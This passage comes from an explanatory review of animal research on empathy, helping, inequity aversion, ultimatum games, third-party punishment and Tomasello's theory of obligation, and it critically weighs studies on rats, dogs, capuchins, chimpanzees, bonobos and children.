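Among the original 24, the rats that switched levers hesitated before going to the food after shocking their neighbour, and they spent less time there. The others ate much as before. Inflexibility doesn't explain the difference, since the others changed levers just as readily as the switchers when the researchers offered three pellets.

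The effect of earlier shocks is harder to interpret. Only two of the 14 rats that had never been shocked switched levers, which is within chance. One explanation is that a rat must know what a shock is like before it can empathise with another rat. Another is that a rat that has been shocked has learned that shocks happen to rats, and may fear that it is next. Fear of the compartment itself cannot fully explain the effect, because the rats with unfamiliar neighbours had received their shocks somewhere else and, as a group, still used the harmful lever less.

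The team also injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the anterior cingulate cortex of 11 rats. This brain region is active in humans and rats when they see others in pain. Compared with 12 rats that received salt water, the treated rats pressed the harmful lever more, but they froze about as much and took about as long to reach their food. The region therefore seems to contribute to avoiding harm. Because the drug was present in every session, the experiment cannot show at which stage the region contributes. It also cannot show whether rats avoid harm out of concern for their neighbour or to relieve their own discomfort, because a rat that does not register its neighbour's pain would have neither motive.

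Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues concluded that a selfish motive could explain all their results. On this account, the neighbour's reactions produce an unpleasant state in the rat, perhaps including fear for its own safety, and the rat avoids the lever that brings this on. The researchers point out that rats also switch levers to avoid loud noise or bright light. A wish for company does not explain much, because the neighbour stayed behind a perforated partition whichever lever the rat pressed. However, rats that switched more tended to have neighbours that spent less time near the partition after a shock, so a rat that liked having its neighbour close might have avoided the lever that drove it away. The researchers did not draw this conclusion, and a correlation among 24 rats would be weak evidence for it.

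In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (2018), rats held back from pressing a lever when a sound warned that it would shock another rat, but held back much more when they would be shocked themselves. After shocking the other rat, they approached it on about a quarter of trials, compared with 13% of trials without a shock. A rat that only wanted to get away from the signs of distress should not walk toward them, though it might do so out of curiosity.

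In a later, harsher version of the test, Hess and colleagues had rats choose between food that came with a shock to the neighbour and no food at all. Female rats gave more shocks for food than males did, according to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a review of these methods by Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025). The 2020 experiment had found no difference between the sexes, and Charron and colleagues think the procedure needs more replication.

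### Freeing a trapped cagemate

Most of the recent argument has been about an experiment without shocks. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, shut a rat in a plastic tube and let its cagemate loose in the arena around it. Within days, free rats learned to push the tube's door open, and then did so quickly. They usually did not open empty tubes or tubes containing objects. They freed cagemates even when a barrier prevented contact afterwards. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both tubes and typically shared the chocolate.

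Retellings tend to overstate the chocolate result. Ruhr University Bochum's press release *How Empathetic Rats Are* (2026) describes the rats as first freeing their companions and then sharing the chocolate. The abstract of the 2011 paper reports that the rats opened both tubes, but not that they freed the cagemate first. The sharing is still striking, because a rat could have opened the chocolate tube first and eaten everything before freeing its companion.

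The psychologist Alan Silberberg, of American University in Washington, and his collaborators have been the most persistent critics. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024), a paper from this group, sets out the case. The rats that kept freeing cagemates without contact afterwards had already learned to open the door in sessions where contact followed, so they may have been continuing a habit. Silberberg's group and, separately, Silva and colleagues tested rats with no such training. These rats did not keep opening the door when the trapped rat escaped into a more distant chamber, as one would expect if they wanted company.

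Critics also suggest that rats like tubes. In 2011, free rats opened a trapped cagemate's tube 77% of the time, but they also opened an empty one 10% of the time, and it is not obvious why they would learn to open an empty tube. Rats burrow, and a plastic tube resembles a tunnel. Hachiga and colleagues locked rats in a tube for ten minutes, released them and shut the door behind them. The rats learned to press a lever to get back in. In a study by Nugroho and colleagues, unrestrained hamsters were inside a tube in about 48 of 120 photographs per session, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Rats that had been locked in a tube for four sessions still spent more time in and near it than expected by chance once they were free to come and go.

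If being locked in does not distress the trapped rat, the free rat has no distress to relieve and no reason to feel sorry for it. The evidence does not quite show that the trapped rat is undistressed, because rats may like a tube with an open end and still dislike being unable to leave it, as people may like a small, quiet room and hate finding the door locked. The lever result is harder to explain away, and suggests at least that ten minutes inside is not very unpleasant.

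Kalamari and colleagues accidentally tested how rats respond to a clearly miserable companion. They began with a much smaller cylinder, in which the trapped rats could not turn round and struggled, urinated and defecated. The free rats avoided the cylinder and never pressed the lever to release them. Critics treat this as evidence against empathy. It does fit a desire to relieve one's own distress better than concern for the trapped rat, because a rat upset by the scene could simply move away, and the free rats did. However, strong fear can prevent an animal from acting on its concern, just as a person can run from a burning car with someone inside and be horrified about it for years. The rats' avoidance therefore does not show that they had no concern.

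Other evidence suggests that the trapped rat's distress matters. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), rats on midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, did not free trapped cagemates. They still opened a tube to get chocolate, so they could evidently work the door, and they had just as much reason to want company. The result is therefore evidence against company as the main motive. It fits very well with the idea that rats free others to relieve their own distress, because a rat that feels no distress would lack that motive. It also fits with concern for the trapped rat, if rats need to feel something before they can care.

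Studies from other laboratories have had mixed results. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (2019), Blystad, Andersen and Johansen taught rats to open the door of a tube before the test. The rats then opened it more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. But in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020), rats kept opening the box when it was empty after a series of trials with a trapped companion. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* (2019) attributed similar behaviour in mice to an interest in the tube.

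Two newer experiments come from the laboratories where Bartal and her colleagues work. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025) ran the test with 32 pairs of rats. Of the free rats, 14 (44%) became regular openers, compared with the usual 50 to 70%. Openers were more sociable with their cagemates than non-openers were, both before the experiment and after the door opened. They may have wanted company more, or cared more about a cagemate they got on with. In another group of rats, the researchers suppressed cells that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. These rats became less sociable, but their helping did not fall significantly, which casts some doubt on the idea that sociability and helping are the same thing.

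Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, addressed the criticism about habit. From the first session, the trapped rat escaped into a part of the arena behind a clear, perforated divider, so opening the door never brought the two rats together. In 12 daily sessions, five of eight rats became openers for a cagemate and four of eight for a stranger of another strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second group of 56 male and female rats, 31 became openers.

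This answers both criticisms fairly directly, but it contradicts the earlier findings with untrained rats and does not explain them. The rats could also see and smell each other despite the divider, so they had less contact but still had company. Eight rats per group are too few to establish that rats help strangers as much as cagemates, although the larger group showed the same pattern.

It was still a surprise that adult rats helped strangers of another strain, since they seldom do so in the ordinary test. Ruzal and colleagues suggest that the divider may make a stranger less threatening. They also suggest that opening the door may lower the free rat's distress by putting more distance between the two animals, which did end up farther apart. If so, the experiment that most weakens the idea that rats open the door for company makes it more plausible that they do it to relieve their own distress,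 by letting an upsetting neighbour out of their part of the arena.

### Soaked rats and shut-in owners

Sato and colleagues (2015) tested rats in a more obviously unpleasant situation. They put one rat in a compartment of water, which rats dislike, and another rat could open a door to let it out onto dry ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, rats learned to open the door, and learned faster if they had been in the water themselves. When they could choose between freeing the companion and getting food, they tended to free the companion first.

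In this design, leaving out the water tests whether the free rats open the door for company. When the other rat was in the same compartment but dry, the free rats did not open the door. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* treats this as strong evidence that they were not seeking company. It is better evidence than the tube experiments provide, because nobody has suggested that rats enjoy the pool. However, the free rats could still have been opening the door to relieve their own distress. A dry rat is not upsetting, so a rat that wanted only that relief would also have left the door shut.

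A 2026 experiment gives another reason to doubt that rats help others for the sake of company. *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, "Ecstasy") disrupts helping behaviour* used a modified water test on 67 pairs of rats, with a different soaked rat for each helper every day so that friendship could not explain the help. MDMA disrupted the rats' helping, even though it generally makes people feel warmer toward others and one might expect it to make rats more eager to let a companion in. But a drug can disrupt behaviour for many reasons, including restlessness or poor attention, so this is weak evidence by itself.

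Dogs are a harder case because they clearly want their owners' company. Van Bourg, Patterson and Wynne (2020) asked the owners of 60 pet dogs to shut themselves in a large box with a door light enough for a dog to move, and to call out in distress. About a third of the dogs freed their owners. Only about a third opened the same box to get food, so many of the failures probably had to do with the door. Nearly as many dogs opened the box when their owners sat inside calmly reading aloud. The owner's distress seems to have had some effect, since the dogs also whined and barked more when they heard it, but the wish to be with the owner could account for most of the rescues.

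### Apes and parrots

Chimpanzees have also helped in experiments where nobody was in distress, which makes it less likely that they were acting to relieve their own distress. They have handed people objects that the people were reaching for, and helped other chimpanzees get food. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an incident that de Waal observed at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. A chimpanzee named Krom tried and failed to get a tyre with water in it off a climbing frame. After she gave up, her nephew Jakie got it down and placed it upright in front of her, with the water still inside. De Waal thought that Jakie understood what she wanted and cared whether she got it. This is a single incident, like Binti Jua's rescue, but Jakie's help was more specific than picking up a small, limp body.

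Chimpanzees have also done badly in some simple tests of generosity. In several experiments, a chimpanzee could choose between food for itself alone and the same food plus some for a partner. In the earliest of these, chimpanzees chose the second option no more often when a partner was present than when they were alone. Later experiments with a different procedure found a preference for sharing. Chimpanzees seem to help more readily when another individual is visibly trying to do something, so some may have failed to share because the partner gave little sign of what it wanted. Primatologists still disagree about how much primates help non-relatives.

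Results for parrots are also mixed. African grey parrots have passed tokens to a neighbour that could exchange them for food when the donor could not. Blue-headed macaws rarely did so in the same test. The grey parrots may have expected the favour back, which would make their giving biological altruism at most, though they were not trying to escape another animal's screams. Both species are intelligent, so intelligence alone does not explain the difference.

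### Telling relief from concern

Psychologists who study humans have faced the same problem. According to Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues, they offer people an easy way to avoid watching someone suffer, which distinguishes those who help because watching upsets them from those who help even when they do not have to watch.

A rat version would add an exit to the apparatus, such as a dark, quiet compartment where the rat could not see, hear or smell its companion. The helper had no such exit in the lever and tube experiments above. If rats freed a soaked companion as often when they could leave as when they could not, relief of their own distress would seem a much less likely motive. If they left, the result would be less clear, because a concerned rat might also flee from something frightening. Experimenters could also check whether rats that left came back, and whether they did so sooner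 when the companion was still in the water.

Relief and concern can also occur together. A parent who comforts a crying baby usually wants the baby to feel better and the crying to stop, and nobody concludes from the second wish that the first is fake.

*The complex affective and cognitive capacities of rats* (2024), Bartal's review in Science, argues that there is compelling evidence that rats can to some extent represent what others need, act to improve their well-being, and so give targeted help, meaning help that fits the other's situation. The evidence that rats respond to distress is good, but the evidence for targeting is weaker, because most of these experiments offered only one useful thing to do. A rat could learn that pushing a door stops something bad without knowing what its companion needs. A better test would require a rat to open one door for a soaked companion and a different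 one for a hungry companion. The case of Jakie and the tyre is closer to this than any of the rat experiments.

*Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026), the paper behind the Bochum press release, treats empathy as a profile of several abilities that species have to different degrees, not as a yes-or-no trait. It concludes that rats have empathy, but less than humans. That seems right if empathy includes emotional contagion, which nearly everyone agrees rats have. It tells us less if empathy means concern for others, because a rat could have a great deal of contagion and no concern.

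Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers on the 2020 lever study, told National Geographic that people's reasons for doing good are as complex as rats'. This is true, but researchers can ask people about their reasons, offer them a way out and compare their answers with what they do, while with rats they have only the behaviour. They also have to explain the rats that do nothing. In the 2026 tube experiments nearly half of the free rats never became regular helpers, and in the lever study 15 of 24 showed no clear change. If the experiments do reveal concern, they reveal it only in some rats, though the others were raised in much the same way.

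## Experiments on fairness, punishment and judging others

Much of human morality consists of objecting to how people behave. People protest when they get less than their share, punish cheats and think badly of someone who was cruel to a stranger. De Waal saw little sign that chimpanzees judge others for cruelty that does not affect them. Objecting to one's own treatment is less demanding, and the best-known experiment in this field tested whether animals do it.

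### Cucumbers and grapes

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested brown capuchin monkeys for inequity aversion, which means objecting to getting less (or more) than another for the same effort. They put two monkeys side by side, separated by mesh. Brosnan gave one monkey a small granite stone, and if it returned the stone within 60 seconds, she gave it a piece of food from a transparent bowl. Then she did the same with the other monkey. All the monkeys had bartered like this for at least two years. They readily traded for cucumber, but given a choice between the two foods, they took a grape over cucumber at least nine times out of ten.

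The monkey under test always went second and only ever got cucumber. What changed was what it saw beforehand. Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, an Emory University news report, gives the share of exchanges that the monkeys completed:

| Condition | What happened before the monkey's turn | Completed exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner traded a stone for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | Partner traded a stone for a grape | 60% |
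| Effort control | Partner got a grape without trading | 20% |
| Food control | No partner; Brosnan put a grape where the partner usually sat | 55% |

In about half of the failed exchanges the monkey did not return the stone, and in the other half it would not take or eat the cucumber. Some monkeys threw the stone or the food out of the chamber. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that capuchins compare their own rewards and effort with those of others, but they could not determine the precise motive from their data.

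The figures come from five females. Males had shown no reaction to inequality in earlier tests. The main difficulty is in the last row of the table, where the monkeys refused cucumber about as often when a grape was placed by an empty seat as when another monkey got the grape. Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that refusals fell during a session when the monkey was alone and rose when it had a partner. But with five monkeys, their statistical test could not have given a p-value below 0.06 even if every monkey had behaved as predicted.

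The effort control is better evidence that the monkeys were making a comparison, because they refused far more often when a partner got a grape for nothing than when a grape lay in front of an empty seat. The result is still ambiguous, because a monkey that sees free grapes might conclude that handing over stones is pointless.

### Disappointment in the experimenter

The simplest rival explanation is disappointment. An animal that has just seen a grape finds cucumber less appealing, whoever gets the grape. In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed a more social version, in which the animal is disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it the better food and did not. This explanation involves only the animal and the experimenter, whereas unfairness also requires a third party who does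 better.

Nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo took part in the experiment. A chimpanzee took a tool out of an apparatus that held one good and one poor piece of food. Either a person or a machine then moved the poor piece within the chimpanzee's reach and dropped the good one into a trap. The chimpanzee could eat the poor piece if it put the tool back. On the neighbouring side, the good piece was always the one within reach, but in half of the sessions no partner was there to eat it. If chimpanzees mind inequity, they should refuse the poor piece more often when a partner gets the better food, whether a person or a machine hands it out. If they are disappointed in the experimenter, they should refuse more often when a person hands out the food than when a machine does.

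In one experiment, chimpanzees refused food 26.1% of the time when a person distributed it and 2.4% of the time when a machine did. When the person distributed it, they refused most often if they had no partner at all, which is hard to reconcile with inequity aversion. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that seeing a rival eat makes it harder to turn food down. The difference between person and machine is uncertain because each chimpanzee met only one of them, and with nine animals in the two groups, a few stubborn individuals could account for much of it.

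Another pair of experiments supports the idea that the experimenter's behaviour matters. According to Scimex's *Chimpanzees can be forgiving when wronged if they know it was unintentional*, chimpanzees were less likely to react badly to the poorer food when they could see that the person was physically unable to reach the better food. People make the same allowance for each other. So even if chimpanzees have no sense of fairness, they may care whether someone could have treated them better, which is arguably closer to resentment than to frustration about food.

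### Sixty thousand observations

Most experiments on inequity have used very few animals. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, therefore collected the original data from 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. All of the studies used tasks in which an animal accepts or rejects what it gets. The researchers compared the odds of a refusal in three ways:

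- When a partner did better, the odds were about 1.3 times as high as in other conditions, but the 95% interval ran from just under 1 to 1.7, so this was not statistically significant.
- When the animals saw someone handle or eat better food, whether or not a partner received it, the odds were about 1.7 times as high, which was significant.
- Among conditions in which the animals saw better food, it made no difference on average whether a partner got it. The interval ran from about 0.7 to 1.4.

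The third comparison is the important one because it distinguishes aversion to inequity from disappointment. The result makes a large, general aversion to inequity very unlikely, but a modest one, or one limited to a few species, remains possible. The estimate for capuchins, the species that first prompted the question, was about 1.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.3, so 30 monkeys were too few to settle the question for them.

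Engelmann is one of the authors, but the team registered its main analysis in advance. It could not get the data from seven studies, only one of which had reported inequity aversion. The exclusion of dogs is a bigger gap, because studies of dogs have often reported inequity aversion. Dogs were left out because experimenters usually count how many times a dog obeys a command before it gives up, which does not fit an accept-or-reject analysis.

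Defenders of the original finding say that the effect depends on details such as how hungry the animals are and whether they sit side by side, and they may be right. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* notes that capuchins consistently return favours of food in experiments, while their reactions to inequity vary with apparently minor features of the test or their housing. The effect could be real and still depend on such details, but the more it does, the less it resembles a sense of fairness that governs how an animal treats others.

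In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) had six bonobos trade tokens for food, with both the better and the worse food always in view. They combined the results with data from an earlier study, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better.

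Radovanović and colleagues then repeated the test on bonobos, again with the person and the machine, and the result was nearly the reverse of the chimpanzees'. Bonobos refused most often when the machine dispensed the food and a partner was there to benefit. Disappointment in a person cannot explain this. Inequity aversion does not fit well either, because it predicts that a partner's presence would also increase refusals when a person hands out the food, and it did not. The researchers have no plausible explanation. Only three of the bonobos met the machine, so the result may not apply to other bonobos.

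Animals of many species will refuse food they would normally eat when they can see something better. In most of these species, there is little evidence that an animal is more likely to refuse because another animal gets the better food, though bonobos may be an exception. Even clear evidence of this would not establish a sense of fairness, because an animal that protests only when it gets less might be thinking only of itself. People sometimes also object to getting more than others. According to the review *Inequity aversion in dogs*, researchers typically do not observe this in other animals, apart from one report about chimpanzees.

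### Chimpanzees and the ultimatum game

Economists study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested responder would accept any offer above zero, but people routinely refuse offers below 20%, and proposers usually offer 40 to 50%.

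Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested 11 chimpanzees with two sliding trays of raisins. The proposer chose a tray and pulled it halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it alone for a minute, after which both lost the food. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2). The other tray varied:

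| Other tray | Share of offers that were 8/2 | Refusals of 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 100% | 11% |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% |

People in the same game refuse 8/2 most often when the proposer could have chosen 5/5, and hardly ever when the only alternative was 10/0, because then 8/2 was the kinder choice. The chimpanzees' refusals of 8/2 did not differ significantly with the alternative, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction. They refused offers of nothing 44% of the time but almost never refused anything else. They showed signs of agitation in under 2% of trials, whereas in an earlier study the same chimpanzees threw tantrums or made threatening displays 40% of the time when they lost their food to another chimpanzee.

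The numbers understate how willing chimpanzees are to refuse, though, because refusing meant keeping still, and in separate checks the chimpanzees often pulled the rod even when it brought them no food. Proposers also failed to tell 10/0 from 8/2 in the checks, so they may have left a partner with nothing through inattention.

Six years later, *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) reported almost the opposite. Proposers chose between a token for an equal split and a token that favoured themselves. The token was worth something only if the partner then cooperated. Chimpanzees mostly chose the equal split, and so did children in a similar game. When the partner had no say, both chimpanzees and children chose the selfish token.

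Differences in design may explain the conflict. Live Science reported that in the earlier games, including the 2007 one, a new round began at once if the responder accepted but only after a full minute if it refused, so a chimpanzee that wanted raisins did best to accept quickly. The 2013 game also used tokens instead of visible food, which may have made it easier for proposers to resist the larger portion.

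The third difference is more damaging to the 2013 result. No responder in Proctor's game refused an offer, even a selfish one, and her team had not taught them that they could. Without refusals the game is not really an ultimatum. Keith Jensen told Bower, who covered the dispute for Science News, that the study if anything suggested that chimpanzees have no sensitivity to fairness. He had a point about the responders, but the proposers' choices still need explaining, because they shared more when they depended on a partner. Proctor, Brosnan and de Waal answered in *How Fairly do Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game?* (2013) that chimpanzees and humans had both behaved fairly, and that why they did so was a separate and harder question.

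Later games suggest that the reason is bargaining. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, gave some responders another source of food. Proposers then tended to make fairer offers, and responders used their position to refuse unequal ones. In a version with two proposers and one responder, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, found that chimpanzees raised their offers when they had to compete. Apes evidently notice what a partner can do to them. People also offer more when a partner can refuse, but they refuse insulting offers even at a loss to themselves, which the apes in the 2007 game almost never did. Frustration may explain some human refusals too. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that adults also turned down many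 unequal offers from a computer, though fewer than from a person.

### Punishing on another's behalf

Third-party punishment means punishing an individual for harm done to someone else. It is closer to moral judgement than refusing cucumber, since the punisher has lost nothing. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues let a chimpanzee watch another steal food from a third. The witness could collapse the thief's food table. Jensen, who took part in the study, told the radio host Hirshon that if chimpanzees had a rule against stealing as such, the theft should upset the witness. Witnesses collapsed the table no more often than in neutral situations, even when the victim was a relative. Chimpanzees who had lost their own food often did collapse it. Riedl concluded that third-party punishment was probably absent in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, according to National Geographic's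 *Unlike Humans, Chimpanzees Only Punish When They've Been Personally Wronged*.

A chimpanzee might disapprove of a theft without wanting to get involved. Natacha Mendes and colleagues (2018) tested whether chimpanzees would make an effort just to watch wrongdoers suffer. One person gave a chimpanzee food and another withheld it. A third person then hit one of them with a stick, and the scene moved out of sight. Chimpanzees could push open a heavy door to keep watching, and they did so more often when the person being hit had withheld food. Six-year-old children paid to watch a similar puppet show, but four- and five-year-olds did not. The chimpanzees' behavior could reflect a desire for justice or for revenge, because the person had withheld food from the same chimpanzee that was watching. A better test would use someone who had withheld food from a different chimpanzee.

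Cleaner wrasse, a type of fish, pass a punishment test that chimpanzees fail. They eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but prefer the clients' mucus, and a client that gets bitten tends to swim away. When a female takes mucus, the male working with her often chases her. Nichola Raihani and colleagues (2010) reproduced this in the laboratory, using plates as clients, fish flakes as parasites and prawn as mucus. They removed the plate if a fish ate prawn. Males chased females that ate prawn, and the females ate less of it afterwards.

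This is third-party punishment by the usual definition, since the client is the one who gets bitten. But the male also loses his meal when the client leaves, so he need not be objecting on the client's behalf. A tendency to attack whoever has just ended the meal would be enough to explain his behavior. For the same reason, a positive result in Riedl's experiment would not have proved that the animals were following a moral rule.

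Chimpanzees do sometimes intervene when they live and work as a group. Malini Suchak and colleagues gave a captive group a task that required cooperation, and some animals who had not worked tried to take the rewards. The others protested or stopped working near these freeloaders, and dominant chimpanzees occasionally helped others against them. Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* reports Suchak's view that the roots of human cooperation may be older than many researchers had thought. The dominant chimpanzees may have disliked disorder around food, and the experiment could not distinguish that motive from taking the victim's side.

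### Looking longer and choosing sides

An animal might also judge others without doing anything about it. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) showed zoo chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees. Some films showed a chimpanzee killing an infant, which also happens in the wild, while others showed adults fighting, chimpanzees hunting a monkey, or peaceful scenes such as nut-cracking. The viewers looked at the infanticide films up to four times as long as the others but showed little agitation. The researchers suggested that chimpanzees recognise such an act as a violation but react emotionally only when it happens in their own group.

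The films of hunting and fighting make it unlikely that violence alone held the viewers' attention, but a long look can mean surprise or curiosity as well as disapproval. Infant research has the same weakness. *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, a 2025 paper on children's fairness, cites evidence that infants as young as four months expect people to divide things equally. Such evidence usually consists of infants looking longer at unequal divisions. They could expect equal division without thinking that people should divide things equally.

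In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden character struggling up a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Afterwards 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper. The study became the best-known evidence that humans evaluate others before they can speak.

Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare (2018) showed bonobos in a Congolese sanctuary a cartoon version of the same scene, then offered them pieces of apple beneath cut-outs of the two characters. Adult bonobos tended to choose the hinderer. They also favoured a person who had snatched a toy over one who had returned it to its owner. In another cartoon, they preferred a character who drove another away from a spot both wanted. Krupenye and Hare thought bonobos saw hindering as a sign of dominance, and that bonobos benefit from being on good terms with dominant individuals.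 So bonobos judge individuals by how they treat others, which is one ingredient of moral judgement, but they seem to be judging who would make a useful ally.

The evidence for the infant result is now much weaker. Several laboratories failed to reproduce it, and then Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2024) coordinated a test in 37 laboratories with 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. The helper was chosen by 49% of them, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. These infants watched the scene on video, while those in 2007 saw it live, and a preference might emerge later or in other situations. Still, the contrast between human infants and bonobos now depends on a human result that by far the largest test did not reproduce.

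### Friends who steal less

Perhaps apes have expectations of particular companions rather than opinions about conduct in general. *Chimpanzees Steal Less From Their Friends*, published in the journal Evolution and Human Behavior, describes one such experiment. Oded Ritov, who led the meta-analysis on inequity, co-wrote the paper, and Bassi (2026) reported on it in October 2026 in *Chimpanzees steal less pineapple from their friends*. The researchers watched 26 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary for 20 months to identify friendships. They then put one chimpanzee in a room with trays of pineapple, which another chimpanzee across a corridor could pull away with a rope. Each victim faced one friend and one non-friend, and each of the 46 pairs had three trials.

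Chimpanzees stole from non-friends 70% of the time and from friends 61% of the time. If the 138 trials were split about evenly, the difference is roughly six thefts. Victims were at first more upset when a friend stole from them, but this difference faded over the trials. Thieves showed more negative emotion when they stole from a non-friend. The corridor kept victims from hitting back immediately, so fear of immediate retaliation is a weak explanation for why chimpanzees stole less from friends. Either affection or a wish to protect a useful friendship would explain it.

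Stealing from a friend six times out of ten hardly counts as following a rule against theft. The victims' anger is more informative, because it suggests they expected better from a friend in particular. This resembles the disappointment in the experimenter in the earlier studies, since both expectations are about how one individual treats another.

### Tomasello on obligation

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello, who co-wrote several of the sceptical chimpanzee studies, bases his theory of morality on this difference between personal expectations and shared standards. He set it out in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) and developed it in a 2020 article on obligation. He grants that great apes feel sympathy for relatives and friends, but argues that they lack the sense of owing something to a partner.

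Tomasello thinks the sense of obligation arose in two steps. Several hundred thousand years ago, early humans came to depend on foraging together and had to choose partners well. Two people who hunted an antelope formed a "we" with a joint goal, and each role had a standard, such as chasing the antelope properly, that applied to whoever filled it. A partner who slacked off could expect a protest and would see that it was just, because he would have made the same protest himself. Tomasello takes obligation to be this pressure from "us" on each partner. Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended it to everyone who shared their culture, and the standards became social norms, patterns of behaviour that group members keep to because others reward conformity or penalise deviation.

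In one experiment by Tomasello's group, three-year-olds worked together to pull in a reward that then divided unequally, and the child who got more often handed some over to make the shares equal. They did this much less when the reward had simply appeared. Chimpanzees rarely shared in either case. In *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found that young children objected to unequal shares, whether they got less than a partner or more, but not when there was no partner. The nine chimpanzees in the study tried to get as much as they could. Children of about three also protest when a puppet breaks the rules of a game or damages someone else's drawing, although they have lost nothing themselves.

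Benozio et al. (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, found a narrower gap between great apes and young children. Apes who believed that another ape had deliberately given them food returned the favour about as often as children did, roughly 75 to 80% of the time. But they were less inclined than children to withhold food from someone who had withheld it from them. This suggests that apes can reciprocate kindness but do less than children to hold others to a standard, much as Tomasello would expect.

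Some researchers doubt that joint commitment is uniquely human. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues watched bonobos and chimpanzees grooming and playing together, and found that they usually exchanged looks or gestures before starting and again before stopping. Children do something similar when they leave a game they have agreed to play, and Tomasello's group had treated this as evidence that the children feel committed. If this behavior shows commitment in three-year-olds, the same reasoning seems to apply to bonobos, unless they are only checking what their partners will do next.

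The comparisons between children and apes may also be uneven. Children usually deal with adults of their own species in a familiar setting, while captive apes deal with human experimenters and machines. Much of the evidence about children comes from a few wealthy countries, and Radovanović and colleagues note that objections to getting more than one's share do not appear consistently across cultures. If this aversion depends on upbringing, it is less likely to come from an ancient adaptation for hunting in pairs.

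One philosophical objection to Tomasello's theory is that some obligations involve no collaboration. Most people think they must not torture a stranger and must rescue a drowning infant, though neither has ever worked with them or could protest at being let down. Tomasello can reply that people extended to others an attitude that began with partners. That may explain how such obligations arose, but it does not obviously explain why they bind anyone. And a person who helped the infant out of sympathy alone would still seem to have done something moral. His theory is therefore more convincing about promises, fair shares and doing one's part than about cruelty and kindness, where the case for animals is strongest.

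It is also unclear what motivates the children. In Leipzig University's *Even young children want to be seen as morally good* (2026), the psychologists Leon Li and Sebastian Grüneisen describe a two-stage development much like Tomasello's, in which children cooperate first with individuals they know and then with the group as a whole. But Li says researchers still need to learn whether children follow their group's norms because they really respect them or to protect their reputation. A child who shares her sweets because others are watching behaves much like a chimpanzee that makes a better offer when its partner has another option.

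## Kindness, killing and social rules in animal groups

In a laboratory, researchers choose the partner, the reward and the length of the encounter. Wild chimpanzees may live with the same companions for decades, and a quarrel can end in their own death or that of an infant. Observers of these groups have recorded both more generous and far more brutal behaviour than experimenters have.

### Comfort, care and peacemaking

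In the 1970s Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen watched what the chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo did after a fight. The opponents often made up. Sometimes a bystander went to the loser and hugged or groomed him, which researchers now call consolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observers have also reported consolation in bonobos, some monkeys, rooks, ravens, dogs, dolphins and horses.

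Evidence is divided on whether consolation, a bystander's friendly contact with the victim of a fight, calms the victim. Chimpanzees scratch and groom themselves when they are tense. Orlaith Fraser and colleagues (2008) found that victims at Chester Zoo did this less after such contact, but Sonja Koski and Elisabeth Sterck (2007) found no such drop at Arnhem. Bystanders may also be making peace on a friend's behalf. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, Roman Wittig and Christophe Boesch (2010) found that when a friend of the aggressor approached the victim, the two opponents tolerated each other better afterwards, much as if they had made up directly.

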